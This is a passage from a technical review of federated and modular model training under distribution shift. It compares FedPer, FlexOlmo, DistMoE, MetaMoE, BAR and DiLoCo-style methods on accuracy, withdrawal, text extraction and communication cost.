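Harmonisation does not change which patients a hospital sees. The share of EXAM's patients who had COVID-19 ranged from 4.9% to 100% across sites, and the average tumour volume at the anal cancer centres ranged from 24 to 121 cubic centimetres. Harmonisation also can't remove differences in treatment policy. EXAM's outcome was the oxygen that patients received, and early in the pandemic many received high-flow oxygen as a precaution. If hospitals differed in how often they did this, their data contain an outcome shift. A hospital with a more cautious policy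 would then need a different model, or the model would have to predict an outcome that depends less on doctors' choices.

### When to adapt the model to a site

Adapting a model to one site removes bias but relies on fewer records. Suppose a clinic's old patients have a 30% risk of a complication, like those at hospital B in the earlier example with outcome shift, and the shared model predicts the pooled 22.8%. That prediction is wrong by 7.2 percentage points however many patients the clinic has. The clinic's own rate is right on average, but its standard error is 10.2 points with 20 old patients, about 7.2 with 41, and 1.7 with 700. The clinic should prefer the shared model until it has about 40 old patients, and then use its own rate.

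Combining the clinic's own rate with the shared prediction can give a smaller error than using either alone. With 20 patients, a weight of one third on the clinic's rate and two thirds on the shared prediction reduces the typical error to 5.9 points. Finding the best weight requires knowing how much the clinic differs from the other sites, which is hard to estimate from 20 patients.

FedPer applies a similar idea to neural networks. The sites train most layers together, but each keeps its own final layers. Manjah, Remacle and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Federated Framework for OMOP-CDM MultiHospital Data*, tested FedPer on predicting readmission within 30 days. They divided one American hospital's records among simulated sites in two ways, one more uneven than the other, and also used synthetic patients.

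| Average score | Local models | FedAvg | FedPer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real records, more uneven | 0.762 | 0.806 | 0.831 |
| Real records, less uneven | 0.731 | 0.842 | 0.841 |
| Synthetic patients | 0.680 | 0.696 | 0.680 |

FedPer did better only when the sites differed more. In that setting, the worst-served site gained the most, with its score rising from 0.757 under FedAvg to 0.822. On the synthetic patients, FedPer lost all the benefit of training across sites. The sites were simulated, so the results don't show how much real hospitals must differ before adaptation helps.

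Zenk and colleagues suggest that tumour models may need adapting to individual institutions before widespread use. A new hospital can't do this with FedPer straight away, because it first needs patients with known outcomes to train its own final layers. Until then, it can use the shared model and record the model's predictions and the patients' outcomes. It can later use these records to judge whether it has enough patients, and differs enough from the other hospitals, to justify a model of its own.

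## FlexOlmo: combining language-model parts trained by separate data owners

In FlexOlmo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), every silo contributes the part it has trained, and the combined model chooses among these parts for each piece of text. This differs from FedPer, in which each hospital keeps its final layers to itself. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) designed FlexOlmo for organisations that can share trained weights but not the underlying text, and that may want to withdraw later. Ai2 (2025) suggests healthcare, government and academia as possible users. Each silo sends its contribution once, so this is a form of one-shot aggregation.

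### Feed-forward layers, experts and routers

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. FlexOlmo represents each token as a list x of 4,096 numbers and passes this list through 32 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which then transforms each token's numbers separately.

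A mixture-of-experts model has several feed-forward parts in each layer, called experts, and a router that decides how much each one contributes. The router has a row of numbers r_i for each expert. It multiplies the row by the token's numbers to get a score, r_i·x, and turns the scores into weights:

p_i = exp(r_i·x) / Σ_j exp(r_j·x).

The output is Σ_i p_i M_i(x), where M_i(x) is the output of expert i. Suppose a layer has three experts, and for some token the maths expert scores 3.0, the code expert 2.6 and the public expert 2.0. The weights p_i are then 49%, 33% and 18%. To save computation, the model runs only the experts with the highest scores, four out of eight in the full version of FlexOlmo.

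Developers normally train the experts and the router together on all the data. FlexOlmo replaces this with separate training at each silo:

1. Every silo receives the same public model, which has 7 billion parameters and was the result of training on a trillion tokens of web text.
2. The silo adds a second expert to each layer, starting as a copy of the public one. It trains this expert and its router row on 50 billion tokens of its own data. The public expert, the public router row and the attention layers stay frozen.
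3. The silo sends its experts and router rows to the server.
4. The server places all the experts side by side and stacks the router rows, without any joint training.

Each router row starts from a rough description of the silo's data. To produce it, the data owner runs 1,000 documents through an existing model that turns each document into a list of numbers, then averages the lists.

The server can also tune the stacked router afterwards. Each silo trains a classifier to find public documents that resemble its own, and the server trains the router rows on those documents. No private text leaves the silo, but the choice of documents reveals what the private text is about.

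### The frozen anchor and the bias term

Freezing the public router row gives all the silos' scores a common reference point. Suppose that, for one token, the public row scores 2 and silo A's row scores 3. Silo B, which could change the public row during training, ends up with a score of 5 for that row and 5.5 for its own. If the server stacked A's and B's rows, B's 5.5 would beat A's 3, even though A's row had the larger lead over the public one. With the public score fixed at 2, B's lead of 0.5 would give it a score of only 2.5.

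Freezing the other layers keeps the experts themselves compatible. Each expert receives its input from the same attention layers and learns to work alongside the same public expert. When Shi and colleagues let each silo train without this arrangement, the average benchmark score fell from 46.7 to 38.8, and the score on maths fell from 51.5 to 19.3. (Both versions left out the final router tuning.)

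The frozen anchor does not teach the router to choose between two silos' experts. A row that only has to separate news articles from general web text may also score highly on computer code, because code doesn't look like general web text either. FlexOlmo therefore adds a negative number b_i to each silo's score, and expert i beats the public expert only if

r_i·x + b_i > r_pub·x.

With b_i = −0.5 and a public score of 2, the silo's row must score above 2.5. The bias makes the row more selective during training, so its expert learns mainly from text typical of the silo. Removing the bias lowered the average test score from 46.7 to 45.8, a small difference with 100 questions per subtask.

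### Why averaging the weights can fail

A simpler approach is to let each silo train a complete copy of the public model and then average the parameters, as in one very long round of FedAvg. This works only while the copies stay close together, because a network multiplies its parameters by one another. For example, suppose a network computes a·b·x and starts at a = b = 1. One silo's training raises a to 3 and another's raises b to 3, so both models compute 3x. Averaging the parameters gives a = b = 2, so the averaged model computes 4x. If each silo had raised its parameter only to 1.1, the averaged model would compute 1.1025x instead of 1.1x, a negligible difference. In this example, the error grows with the square of the change in each silo's parameter.

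In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) started with a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 31.3 and trained separate versions of it for maths, code, tool use and safety. Averaging these models raised the score to 36.9 when they had only been fine-tuned. When some had first gone through further large-scale training on their own domain, the averaged model scored 6.5, far below the starting model.

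Weight averaging can beat FlexOlmo when training is light. In *MetaMoE*, Jiang, Chen and Pan (2026) made small adjustments to an 8-billion-parameter language model for three sets of common-sense questions, and weight averaging scored 80.5% while FlexOlmo scored 77.5%. On three very different image tasks (pets, flowers and satellite pictures), however, weight averaging scored 74.2% and FlexOlmo 92.9%.

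Ensembling avoids the problem by averaging the models' predictions, as DRoL does. In the small example, this gives exactly 3x.

### Results with four and eight datasets

Shi and colleagues first combined the public model with experts for maths, code and educational text. The averages below cover eight groups of benchmarks, including maths and coding. The weighted versions of averaging and ensembling give more weight to models that better predict the text of the test question.

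| | Average | Maths | Coding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public model | 36.9 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| Maths model alone | 42.5 | 50.4 | 18.1 |
| Weighted weight averaging | 42.2 | 18.5 | 14.8 |
| Weighted ensembling | 43.4 | 21.2 | 22.3 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 | 50.7 | 17.3 |
| Joint training, same compute, half the data | 46.3 | 49.4 | 22.2 |
| Joint training, twice the compute, all the data | 51.5 | 53.4 | 27.0 |

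FlexOlmo closed about three quarters of the gap between the public model and joint training on all the data. Maths accounts for 83% of its lead over ensembling when we add up the differences across the eight groups. Ensembling may do badly in maths because a model that predicts a question's text well is not necessarily good at answering it.

Choosing the best single model for each group of benchmarks would give an average of 46.4, 1.4 points below FlexOlmo. That choice would therefore provide most of FlexOlmo's gain, but it is hard to make in advance. When Shi and colleagues asked a language model to name each question's domain and sent the question to the matching model, the average was only 40 to 41.

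FlexOlmo scored an average of 52.4 on a wider set of benchmarks when it included the experts from all seven silos. The public model scored 42.4, and an ensemble of the two best-matching models scored 47.6. Shi and colleagues report an average improvement of 41% over the public model, but the improvement calculated from the averages in their tables is 30% for the four datasets and 24% for the eight.

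Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *FlexMoRE*, retested the published version, which lacks the educational-text expert. On six groups of general benchmarks it averaged 44.7 with two active experts per token, 45.5 with four and 41.3 with all seven. The public and maths experts on their own scored 47.8, so the other five lowered the average on these tests. (The six groups exclude coding and news writing, where some of those experts should help.)

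Pirchert and colleagues then compressed the experts by replacing the difference between each silo's weights and the public weights with the product of two thin matrices, which can store only the main directions of change. The average rose to 47.2 with four active experts, although the model had a third of the parameters. They conclude that many domains don't need a full-sized expert. The average may also have risen because compression pulls each expert back towards the public one and limits the harm it does outside its own domain. Part of the gain may also come from choosing the amount of compression on one of the six benchmark groups used for the test.

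### Withdrawal and text extraction

The server removes a silo from the model by deleting the silo's experts and router rows. In the three-expert example, deleting the maths expert leaves the code expert with 65% of the weight and the public expert with 35%. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news, but its performance on other tasks changed little.

The FlexOlmo paper says that removing a module guarantees the complete removal of its data. This is true of the version without router tuning, because no other parameter depends on that silo. Tuning adjusts all the router's rows together, partly on public documents that the silo's own classifier selected, so a strict removal would mean repeating the tuning without those documents. Removing a module also doesn't affect existing copies of the model. Ai2 has published FlexOlmo's weights, and anyone who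 has downloaded them can keep using every expert.

The shared weights can also reveal training text. To measure this, Shi and colleagues took 10,000 documents from the maths data and gave the model the first 32 tokens of each. They generated ten 256-token continuations per document and counted a document as extracted if any of them was at least 90% similar to the original.

| Model | Documents extracted |
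| --- | --- |
| Public model, never trained on the maths data | 0.1% |
| Maths expert alone | 1.6% |
| FlexOlmo with the maths expert | 0.7% |

The 0.1% comes from openings with an obvious continuation. To check the attack, the researchers also ran it on a model they had deliberately overfitted with 100 passes over a small dataset, and extracted 60%.

The 1.6% figure is more relevant to a silo deciding whether to take part, because someone who holds the combined weights can switch off the other experts, and the server receives the silo's expert separately. Shi and colleagues think the maths result is probably an upper bound, because they describe the maths data as the smallest set and trained on it for three passes. But their data table lists 20.3 billion tokens for maths and 9.9 billion for Reddit posts. Training on 50 billion tokens would mean about five passes over the Reddit data, so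 the extraction rate for Reddit posts could be higher.

A publisher may find a rate of 1.6% acceptable. If the same rate held for a hospital with 100,000 clinical notes, someone who knew how the notes began could recover 1,600 of them. For sensitive data, Shi and colleagues recommend training the expert with differential privacy, but they did not test how much this would reduce accuracy.

### Router scores that are not comparable

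The frozen public row fixes the reference point for the scores but not their scale. If the code silo's row in the three-expert example were one and a half times as long, its score would rise from 2.6 to 3.9 and its weight from 33% to 64%, ahead of the maths expert. Training on the code silo's text would do little to prevent this, because on that text a lead of 4 over the public score already gives the code expert 98% of the weight, and a lead of 6 gives 99.8%, so the output is almost the same.

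Singha, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *DISTMOE*, add that the experts' outputs can differ in scale as well. They rewrite the layer's output as

h_pub + Σ_i p_i Δ_i,

where h_pub is the public expert's output and Δ_i is the difference between expert i's output and h_pub. If two experts have equal weights but one has a Δ five times as long, that expert dominates the result whether or not it suits the question.

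Their method, DistMoE, adds a second training stage at each silo. The silo freezes its expert and attaches a small linear layer to the expert's output. It then trains this layer and its router on its own data and 19,000 public examples, with a penalty that pushes the values of Δ towards a standard normal distribution. In one test, the largest typical Δ among the silos was 58% greater than the smallest before this stage and 2% greater afterwards. The difference was also 2% after training without the penalty, so the penalty contributed little to matching the sizes.

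Singha and colleagues treated each of five collections of questions about images as a silo. The table shows scores for a public model with 2.7 billion parameters. The first two tests use the same kinds of questions as two of the silos.

| | Public model | FlexOlmo | DistMoE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GQA: scenes and objects | 32.8 | 54.8 | 56.5 |
| TextVQA: text in pictures | 31.8 | 41.6 | 41.9 |
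| ScienceQA: school science | 69.3 | 62.8 | 66.3 |
| POPE: is an object present? | 80.5 | 75.0 | 80.5 |
| LLaVA-Bench: open-ended questions | 73.3 | 52.0 | 55.9 |

Both combined models improved greatly on questions like those in the silos' data. On the other three tests, FlexOlmo was worse than the public model it started from, and DistMoE recovered only some of the loss, except on POPE. A target site whose questions are unlike any of the silos' might therefore do better with the public model. With a smaller public model, DistMoE scored only about 0.2 to 1.1 points higher than FlexOlmo on the same question-answering tests. Most of the published scores come from a single training run.

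The router also sometimes chose experts badly after this correction. When Singha and colleagues deleted the TextVQA silo's expert from the version based on the smaller model, the TextVQA score rose from 42.7 to 45.2. Deleting the GQA expert lowered the same score to 34.8. The study does not show whether FlexOlmo's own router tuning, which uses only public documents, would have worked as well as DistMoE, because its tuned version of FlexOlmo trains the router on pooled private samples as well as public data.

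### Experts trained on a single domain

Jiang and colleagues also criticise FlexOlmo for training each expert only on its own silo's data, even though the router may later learn from public documents that the expert has never processed. They add that these documents can be very similar to one another, because FlexOlmo selects them only by their resemblance to the silo's data.

MetaMoE selects documents that are both relevant and varied. It gives a pair of documents a value of u²v²(1 − s²), where u and v are their relevance scores and s is their similarity to each other. Two near-duplicates, each with relevance 0.9, that have a similarity of 0.9 get a value of 0.12. Replacing one with a less relevant document (0.7) that has a similarity of 0.2 to the other raises the value to 0.38. For larger sets, the determinant of the similarity matrix replaces 1 − s².

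The silo then trains its expert on the selected public documents and its private data. MetaMoE's router also uses the average of all the tokens in a text, since a word may need different experts in different contexts. Finally, the server fine-tunes the whole combined model on the public documents.

On the common-sense questions with the 8-billion-parameter model, MetaMoE scored 81.6%, compared with 77.5% for FlexOlmo and 80.5% for weight averaging. Removing the added context from the router lowered MetaMoE's score to 79.4%, removing the varied selection lowered it to 80.3%, and removing public documents from expert training lowered it to 81.0%. Training on a single domain was therefore the smallest of the three problems on these questions. It mattered more on the image tasks, where adding public documents to expert training raised accuracy by 1.5 to 2.2 points.

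Two other studies support mixed training more strongly. When Morrison and colleagues fine-tuned a maths expert only on maths instructions, its overall score was 25.8, below the starting model's 31.3. Adding general instructions raised the score to 36.8. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) reports that models each trained on a single objective merged poorly, while models trained on mixtures performed well across a wide range of merging weights.

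Jiang and colleagues also claim that MetaMoE protects privacy better than FlexOlmo, whose router rows start as an average of private documents. MetaMoE averages private and public documents together and keeps the number of private ones secret. This hides little if most of the documents are private. With 10,000 private and 500 public documents, the private average makes up 95% of the row, and an attacker who guesses the number 10,000 can calculate that average exactly.

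### Post-training and the cost to withdrawal

After a language model's initial training, developers usually post-train it to follow instructions, use tools and refuse harmful requests. Morrison and colleagues, some of whom also worked on FlexOlmo, found that freezing the shared layers fails during post-training. With those layers frozen, an expert trained for tool use scored 20.3 on tool use, barely above the 19.6 of a model without that training. The expert had to learn new tokens that mark function calls, but the layers that represent tokens were frozen. Unfreezing those layers raised the score to 46.4.

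BAR keeps the shared layers frozen while an expert trains on large amounts of domain text. It unfreezes the token layers for instruction training and all the shared layers for reinforcement learning, where the model learns from automatically checked answers. The server then averages the silos' versions of the shared layers and trains a router. With experts for maths, code, tool use and safety, BAR scored 49.1 overall. A single model retrained on all the data scored 50.5, or 47.8 without the large-scale domain training. On chat, however, BAR scored 38.7, compared with 48.9 for the starting model.

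Developers can also replace a single expert. Swapping in a better code expert raised BAR's coding score from 33.4 to 49.9, and no other category dropped by more than half a point. But as published, BAR isn't suitable for silos that can't share text, because it trains the router on a sample of instruction data from every domain. Public documents might work instead, as in FlexOlmo, but Morrison and colleagues did not test this.

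All three remedies make it harder for a silo to withdraw. In BAR, a departing silo has already influenced the averaged attention layers. MetaMoE's final fine-tuning adjusts every expert while the departing silo's expert is present. The basic form of DistMoE averages the silos' versions of the public router row. The server could recompute the averages in BAR and DistMoE if it kept each silo's version, but it would have to repeat MetaMoE's last stage of training. A group that expects members to leave may prefer the original FlexOlmo without router tuning and accept a slightly lower score.

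### Broad benchmarks and a defined target

Shi and colleagues' averages weight every group of benchmarks equally, so they measure how well FlexOlmo does on an even mixture of tests. That mixture doesn't match the needs of any particular target population. The ranking can change for a site with a narrower purpose, as these scores from the eight-dataset experiment show.

| | Best single model | Ensembling | FlexOlmo |
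| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing news | 77.7 | 73.6 | 80.7 |
| Questions on scientific papers | 52.0 | 46.3 | 54.3 |
| Writing poems | 67.5 | 54.4 | 62.2 |
| Maths | 53.1 | 23.1 | 48.5 |
| Coding | 21.0 | 24.0 | 17.2 |

Based on this table, a newsroom would choose FlexOlmo and a software company ensembling. A site that knows roughly which tasks its users will have can weight the scores accordingly, much as FedPALS weights silos by the target's label proportions.

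The datasets were also easier to tell apart than those of real silos in the same field. One research team prepared them all, and it created the news and creative-writing sets by running a classifier over the web collection that also supplied the public data. The classifiers that later selected public documents for router tuning could distinguish every silo's data from the public data with more than 95% accuracy. Discharge letters from two hospitals would be far more alike, so the router would have far fewer differences to use.

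The way the Reddit data was prepared may also have raised the score on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects, in the eight-dataset experiment. Shi and colleagues chose which forums to include by searching the posts with queries adapted from MMLU's test questions. They then had another language model rewrite the posts as exam questions in similar formats. However, FlexOlmo also improved on MMLU in the four-dataset test, which did not include Reddit.

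FlexOlmo's router should cope well with a change in the mix of topics, because it sets new weights for every token and needs no information about the target in advance. It may cope less well with an outcome shift, because it scores experts by how the text looks. For example, if two hospitals treat the same condition differently and a third asks the combined model what to do next, the router may pick the expert trained on the letters worded most like the question, even if the third hospital follows the other hospital's practice.

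## Communication and computation cost against robustness to shift

A FlexOlmo silo contributes once, whereas federated averaging may send a model of the same size back and forth a hundred times. But across the methods described so far, the amount of data a silo sends is only weakly related to which shifts the method can handle.

### What each silo sends

A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 GB at two bytes per parameter. In 100 rounds of FedAvg, each silo downloads and uploads it 100 times, which comes to 200 × 14 GB = 2.8 TB. The table assumes the same model size for every method except FACE, which estimates a treatment effect from 20 covariates. (Nobody has tried DRoL with a model this large. The row is there for scale.)

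| | Exchanges | Volume per silo | Computation at the silo | Disclosed | Shift covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FedAvg | 100 | 2.8 TB | Local training every round | Updates, or only their sum | None |
| SCAFFOLD | 100 | 5.6 TB | As FedAvg | As FedAvg | None, but corrects drift |
| Agnostic federated averaging, 10 groups | 100 | 2.8 TB + 32 kB | As FedAvg, plus losses | Also each group's loss and size | Any mixture of the groups |
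| FedPALS | 100 | 2.8 TB + label proportions | As FedAvg | Also each silo's label proportions | Label shift |
| DRoL, uncorrected | 1 | 14 GB | One full training run | Each silo's finished model | Covariate shift; outcome relations that are mixtures of the silos' |
| FlexOlmo | 1 | 22.6 GB | Training on 50 billion tokens | Each silo's expert | Changes in the mix of topics |
| FACE | 1 | 34 kB (target), 1 kB (source) | A few small regressions | Summary statistics | Covariate shift; drops sites with a clear outcome shift |

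The 32 kB for agnostic federated averaging comes from four numbers for each of ten groups in each of 100 rounds, at eight bytes per number. Ro and colleagues say that their method sometimes needs fewer rounds than FedAvg, which would save more than 32 kB.

A FlexOlmo owner downloads the public model once (14 GB) and uploads one expert. The full model has 37 billion parameters, 7 billion of them in the public model, so each of the seven added experts has about 4.3 billion and takes up 8.6 GB.

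For FACE, the target site has 65 estimates: 21 covariate means (20 covariates and a constant), 21 outcome-model parameters for each of the two treatments, an average prediction and a correction. Their covariance matrix has 65 × 65 = 4,225 entries, or 34 kB. Han and colleagues use it to calculate how errors in the target's estimates carry over into the other sites' results. A source site receives 63 numbers and returns 65, about 1 kB in all.

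FACE transfers very little data mainly because its models are small. A logistic model with 20 inputs has 21 parameters, or 168 bytes, so 100 rounds of FedAvg would move 33.6 kB per silo, counting both directions, which is almost exactly the size of FACE's matrix. FACE does reduce coordination, because the hospitals have to organise one exchange instead of 100. However, the matrix can reveal more than a model update. For two yes/no covariates, the matrix and the means together give the number of patients who have both conditions, which may be only one.

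For large models, computation can take longer than communication. A one-gigabit-per-second connection carries 2.8 TB in about six hours. Shi and colleagues trained FlexOlmo's public model on a trillion tokens using 512 H100 processors for three days, or about 37,000 processor-hours. Training on an owner's 50 billion tokens would take a twentieth of that, roughly 1,800 processor-hours, plus somewhat more because the owner's model has two experts in each layer. An organisation with eight H100s would need at least nine or ten days.

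FlexOlmo also moves some of the computation to whoever runs the combined model. The full version uses 20 billion parameters per token, nearly three times as many as the public model. In a separate test with three experts, FlexOlmo averaged 52.8 on benchmarks, compared with 49.8 for an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model trained with the same amount of computation. But FlexOlmo used 2.5 times as much computation to produce each answer.

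The table leaves out the data transferred during tuning. Trying three penalty values in FedPALS, for example, raises the total transfer to 8.4 TB. DRoL's bias correction requires each silo to receive the other silos' models, which adds 9 × 14 GB = 126 GB per silo when there are ten silos.

### Lower bounds on the number of rounds

FedAvg takes many local steps in order to need fewer rounds. The standard comparison is minibatch SGD, in which each silo spends the whole round estimating one gradient at the shared model and the server then takes one step. Let R be the number of rounds, K the number of gradients each silo computes per round, H the largest curvature of any silo's loss, and B the distance from the starting point to the best parameters. For convex losses, Woodworth, Patel and Srebro (2020), in *Minibatch vs Local SGD for Heterogeneous Distributed Learning*, prove that minibatch SGD's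 excess loss is at most of order

HB²/R,

plus a noise term that shrinks as the silos compute more gradients. Differences between the silos do not enter this bound at all. An accelerated version, which uses momentum, achieves HB²/R². Ignoring constant factors and noise, reducing the excess loss to a hundredth of HB² takes 100 rounds with the plain version and 10 with the accelerated one.

FedAvg's guarantees depend on how much the silos differ, which researchers have measured in three ways. The table gives the value of each measure for the earlier two-silo example, where the curvatures are 1 and 9 and the gradients at the joint optimum are 0.9 and −0.9.

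| Measure | What it compares | Value in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ζ* | Typical size of the silos' gradients at the joint optimum | 0.9 |
| ζ | Gap between the silos' gradients and the average gradient, anywhere | Unlimited |
| τ | Difference between the silos' curvatures and the average curvature | 4 |

Woodworth and colleagues prove that once ζ* exceeds about HB/√R, FedAvg cannot beat minibatch SGD on some problems, however many local steps it takes. They also compared the two methods on an ordinary task, training logistic models to separate even from odd digits. Each of 25 machines had its own pair of digits, and they varied how much of each machine's data came from its pair. FedAvg did worse than minibatch SGD unless ζ* was very small and K was large.

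Even ζ* = 0 does not guarantee that local steps help. Patel, Glasgow and colleagues (2024), in *The Limits and Potentials of Local SGD for Distributed Heterogeneous Learning*, give an example that can be adapted to hospitals. One hospital treats only young patients, another treats only old ones, and the model has one predicted risk for each group. Suppose the true risks are 5% and 20%. Predicting these values is optimal for both hospitals, so ζ* = 0. If both predictions start at zero, the first hospital learns the 5% and leaves the other prediction at zero, while the second learns the 20%. Averaging gives 2.5% and 10%, and the next round gives 3.75% and 15%. Each round only halves the error, however long the hospitals train between rounds.

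In this example, the server could reach the right answer in one round by doubling the averaged change. But Patel, Glasgow and colleagues construct other problems with ζ* = 0 on which no choice of step sizes gets FedAvg's excess loss below the order of HB²/R. They also prove that, even when ζ* is small, no method in a broad class can beat the accelerated rate of HB²/R². The class covers methods in which a silo changes a parameter only after some gradient, its own or another silo's, has had a nonzero entry for that parameter. Accelerated minibatch SGD is therefore the best possible method in this class if only ζ* is known about the silos.

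Bounding ζ guarantees that local steps help, but the condition is too strict to be useful. For quadratic losses, it requires all silos to have the same curvature, which is why ζ is unbounded in the example.

Limiting the difference in curvature works better. Patel, Stich and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Smoothness Constant?*, prove that for convex losses without noise, FedAvg's excess loss is at most of order

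HB²/(KR) + (Hτ²)^(1/3) B²/R^(2/3) + (Hζ*²B⁴)^(1/3)/R^(2/3).

More local steps shrink only the first term. FedAvg has a better guarantee than plain minibatch SGD if τ is below about H/√R and ζ* is below about HB/√R. With 100 rounds, the curvatures may therefore differ by at most about a tenth of H. They differ by 4/9 of H in the two-silo example and by half of H in the example with young and old patients, so neither example meets the condition. The condition becomes stricter as R grows, so the case for local steps is strongest when a federation can run only a few rounds. A lower bound in the same paper nearly matches this result, so in most cases a better analysis of FedAvg could improve the guarantee only slightly.

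Correcting for drift relaxes the condition. According to *SCAFFOLD under Hessian Similarity*, a version of SCAFFOLD has an excess loss of order (H/K + τ)B²/R when the gradients are exact, so extra local steps help until K reaches about H/τ. This extends the earlier result for quadratic losses to all smooth convex losses. If the silos' curvatures differ by 1% of H, 100 local steps could reduce the number of rounds about a hundredfold. The silos must do more computation in exchange, because the version analysed computes as many gradients for the control variates as for training.

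Contacting fewer silos per round may not reduce total traffic. *Hessian-Similar Optimization with Capped Participation* (2026) considers a server that can reach at most s of m silos in a round. For some problems, the number of rounds must grow at least in proportion to m/s, so halving s doubles the minimum number of rounds and leaves the minimum number of uploads unchanged.

These are all worst-case results, mostly for convex losses, so local steps may still work well for a particular neural network. They also measure the average loss across silos, not the loss on the target.

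### Low-communication training on unlike data

Very long local training has been tested mainly on language models. In *DiLoCo* (2023), eight copies of a 150-million-parameter model were each trained for 500 local steps between exchanges. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes the method as a variant of FedAvg. The silos use AdamW, a common optimiser for language models, and the server applies a second optimiser with momentum to the averaged change. This gives the server its own step size, like the doubling in the hospital example.

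DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02, better than a baseline that exchanged gradients at every step, with 500 times less communication. For a 14 GB model and 64,000 steps, the baseline would move about 1.8 PB per silo, while DiLoCo would move 3.6 TB in 128 rounds. That is low by data-centre standards, but more than the 100 rounds of FedAvg in the table would move.

In the DiLoCo experiment, eight copies of the model trained on shards with different distributions. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on AI governance, lists robustness to such shards among the benefits of DiLoCo-style methods and suggests that these methods could allow training on privately held data. The experiment is weak support for this because all the shards came from C4, one collection of web text, and by default the copies started from a model already trained on C4 for 24,000 steps. Hospitals that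 cannot pool their records could not train a starting model on all of them, though a public model might serve the same purpose.

Much of the later work changes when the copies communicate. Streaming DiLoCo, for instance, sends updates while training continues. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) is designed to make training resilient, and *HeLoCo* (Al Asif, Diem and colleagues, 2026) deals with differences in both data and speed. In HeLoCo, five workers train a small model on text in several languages, and the server applies each update as soon as it arrives. A slow worker's update may be out of date by then, so HeLoCo reduces any part of it that points against the direction in which the shared model has been moving. The table gives the final training loss when the workers ran at different speeds.

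| | Similar data | Unlike data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HeLoCo | 7.35 | 7.91 |
| Look-ahead method | 7.41 | 7.96 |
| Delayed updates with ordinary momentum | 7.89 | 8.29 |

Training on data that differed between silos raised the loss by 0.40 to 0.56, whereas HeLoCo's loss was only 0.05 or 0.06 lower than the look-ahead method's. A loss of 7.35 corresponds to a perplexity of about 1,600, so these language models are very weak and the results may not hold for useful ones.

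The experiment also shows how saving time can change the population that a model serves. The fastest worker supplied 58.2% of all updates, and the two slowest together supplied 12%. If the workers were hospitals, the one with the fastest computers would have the most influence on the model, even if its patients differed from the target population. Al Asif and colleagues tried giving slow workers fewer local steps, which brought every worker's share of the updates to between 19% and 22% but did not consistently lower the loss. A server could instead keep the fast workers' extra updates and give each update less weight.

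### Fewer predictors

Federations of hospitals often use logistic models, where it is easier to cut the number of predictors than the number of rounds. In *Feasibility of Fully Data-Driven Federated Learning on Large Observational Health Data*, Fridgeirsson and Reps divided IPCI, a Dutch health database, into five simulated sites. They predicted dementia, lung cancer and hospital readmission with two sets of models, both of which used age and sex. One set added an indicator for every condition recorded in the past year, and the other added 63 curated predictors, which are conditions defined in advance.

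The curated predictors greatly shortened training, especially federated training, without materially changing the AUC. Federated and pooled models had very similar AUCs. The sites ran on a single machine, so the training times exclude network delays and encryption.

A model with 65 predictors and a constant takes up 528 bytes, and 100 rounds move about 106 kB per site. With 10,000 condition indicators, the total would be about 16 MB, which is still trivial. The saving is much larger for FACE because its covariance matrix grows with the square of the number of covariates, from 320 kB with 65 covariates to 7.2 GB with 10,000. Using fewer predictors also helps with differential privacy, since the same noise per parameter gives a noise vector with a length of about 8 instead of 100.

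This study cannot show whether fewer predictors make a model more robust to shift, because all five sites came from the same database. A short list of predictors could help by leaving out codes that only some hospitals use, but it could also cause an outcome shift by omitting a predictor such as frailty.

### Where robustness adds to the cost

Extra communication rounds cannot fix a model that converges to the wrong value. In the first example with hospitals A and B, weighting by size gives a predicted complication rate of 8.75%, while the true rate in the target population is 12.5%. Suppose each round closes half of the remaining gap to 8.75%, starting from zero. The prediction is 8.74% after ten rounds, and the next 90 rounds change it by less than 0.01 percentage points. Weighting by two density ratios, one for each age group, removes the entire 3.75-point error. The ratios take up 16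 bytes, but computing them requires the age distribution of the target population.

More computation doesn't reliably buy robustness either. FedDG, for example, was much slower than FedAvg on Camelyon17 and less accurate.

Using information about the target has a drawback if it means discarding data. Ro and colleagues trained one keyboard model only on Argentine users. Its perplexity in Argentina was 55.0, compared with 56.0 for FedAvg on all users and 53.4 for worst-case training on all users. Relative to FedAvg, discarding the other users' data therefore lowered perplexity by 1.0, while keeping all the data and changing the weights lowered it by 2.6. The methods ranked the same way for answers in the forum data, with perplexities of 52.9 for training only on answers, 53.1 for FedAvg and 51.9 for worst-case training.

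Changing the weights can make training harder or easier. In the two-silo example, moving from equal weights to 0.9 and 0.1 shifts the joint optimum from 0.9 to 0.5. The disagreement between gradients at the optimum, ζ*, rises from 0.9 to 1.5, which tends to increase the number of rounds. The difference in curvature, τ, falls from 4 to 2.4, which tends to reduce the number of rounds. Methods that handle more kinds of shift therefore don't necessarily need more rounds.

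Robustness to shift conflicts most clearly with privacy. Density-ratio corrections can work with totals over all the silos, but FedPALS, DRoL and FACE need information about each silo separately, which secure aggregation would hide. Under outcome shift, outcomes from the target's own patients may be needed even if the silos disclose all their data. Collecting those outcomes takes staff time and perhaps months of follow-up, which the table does not include.
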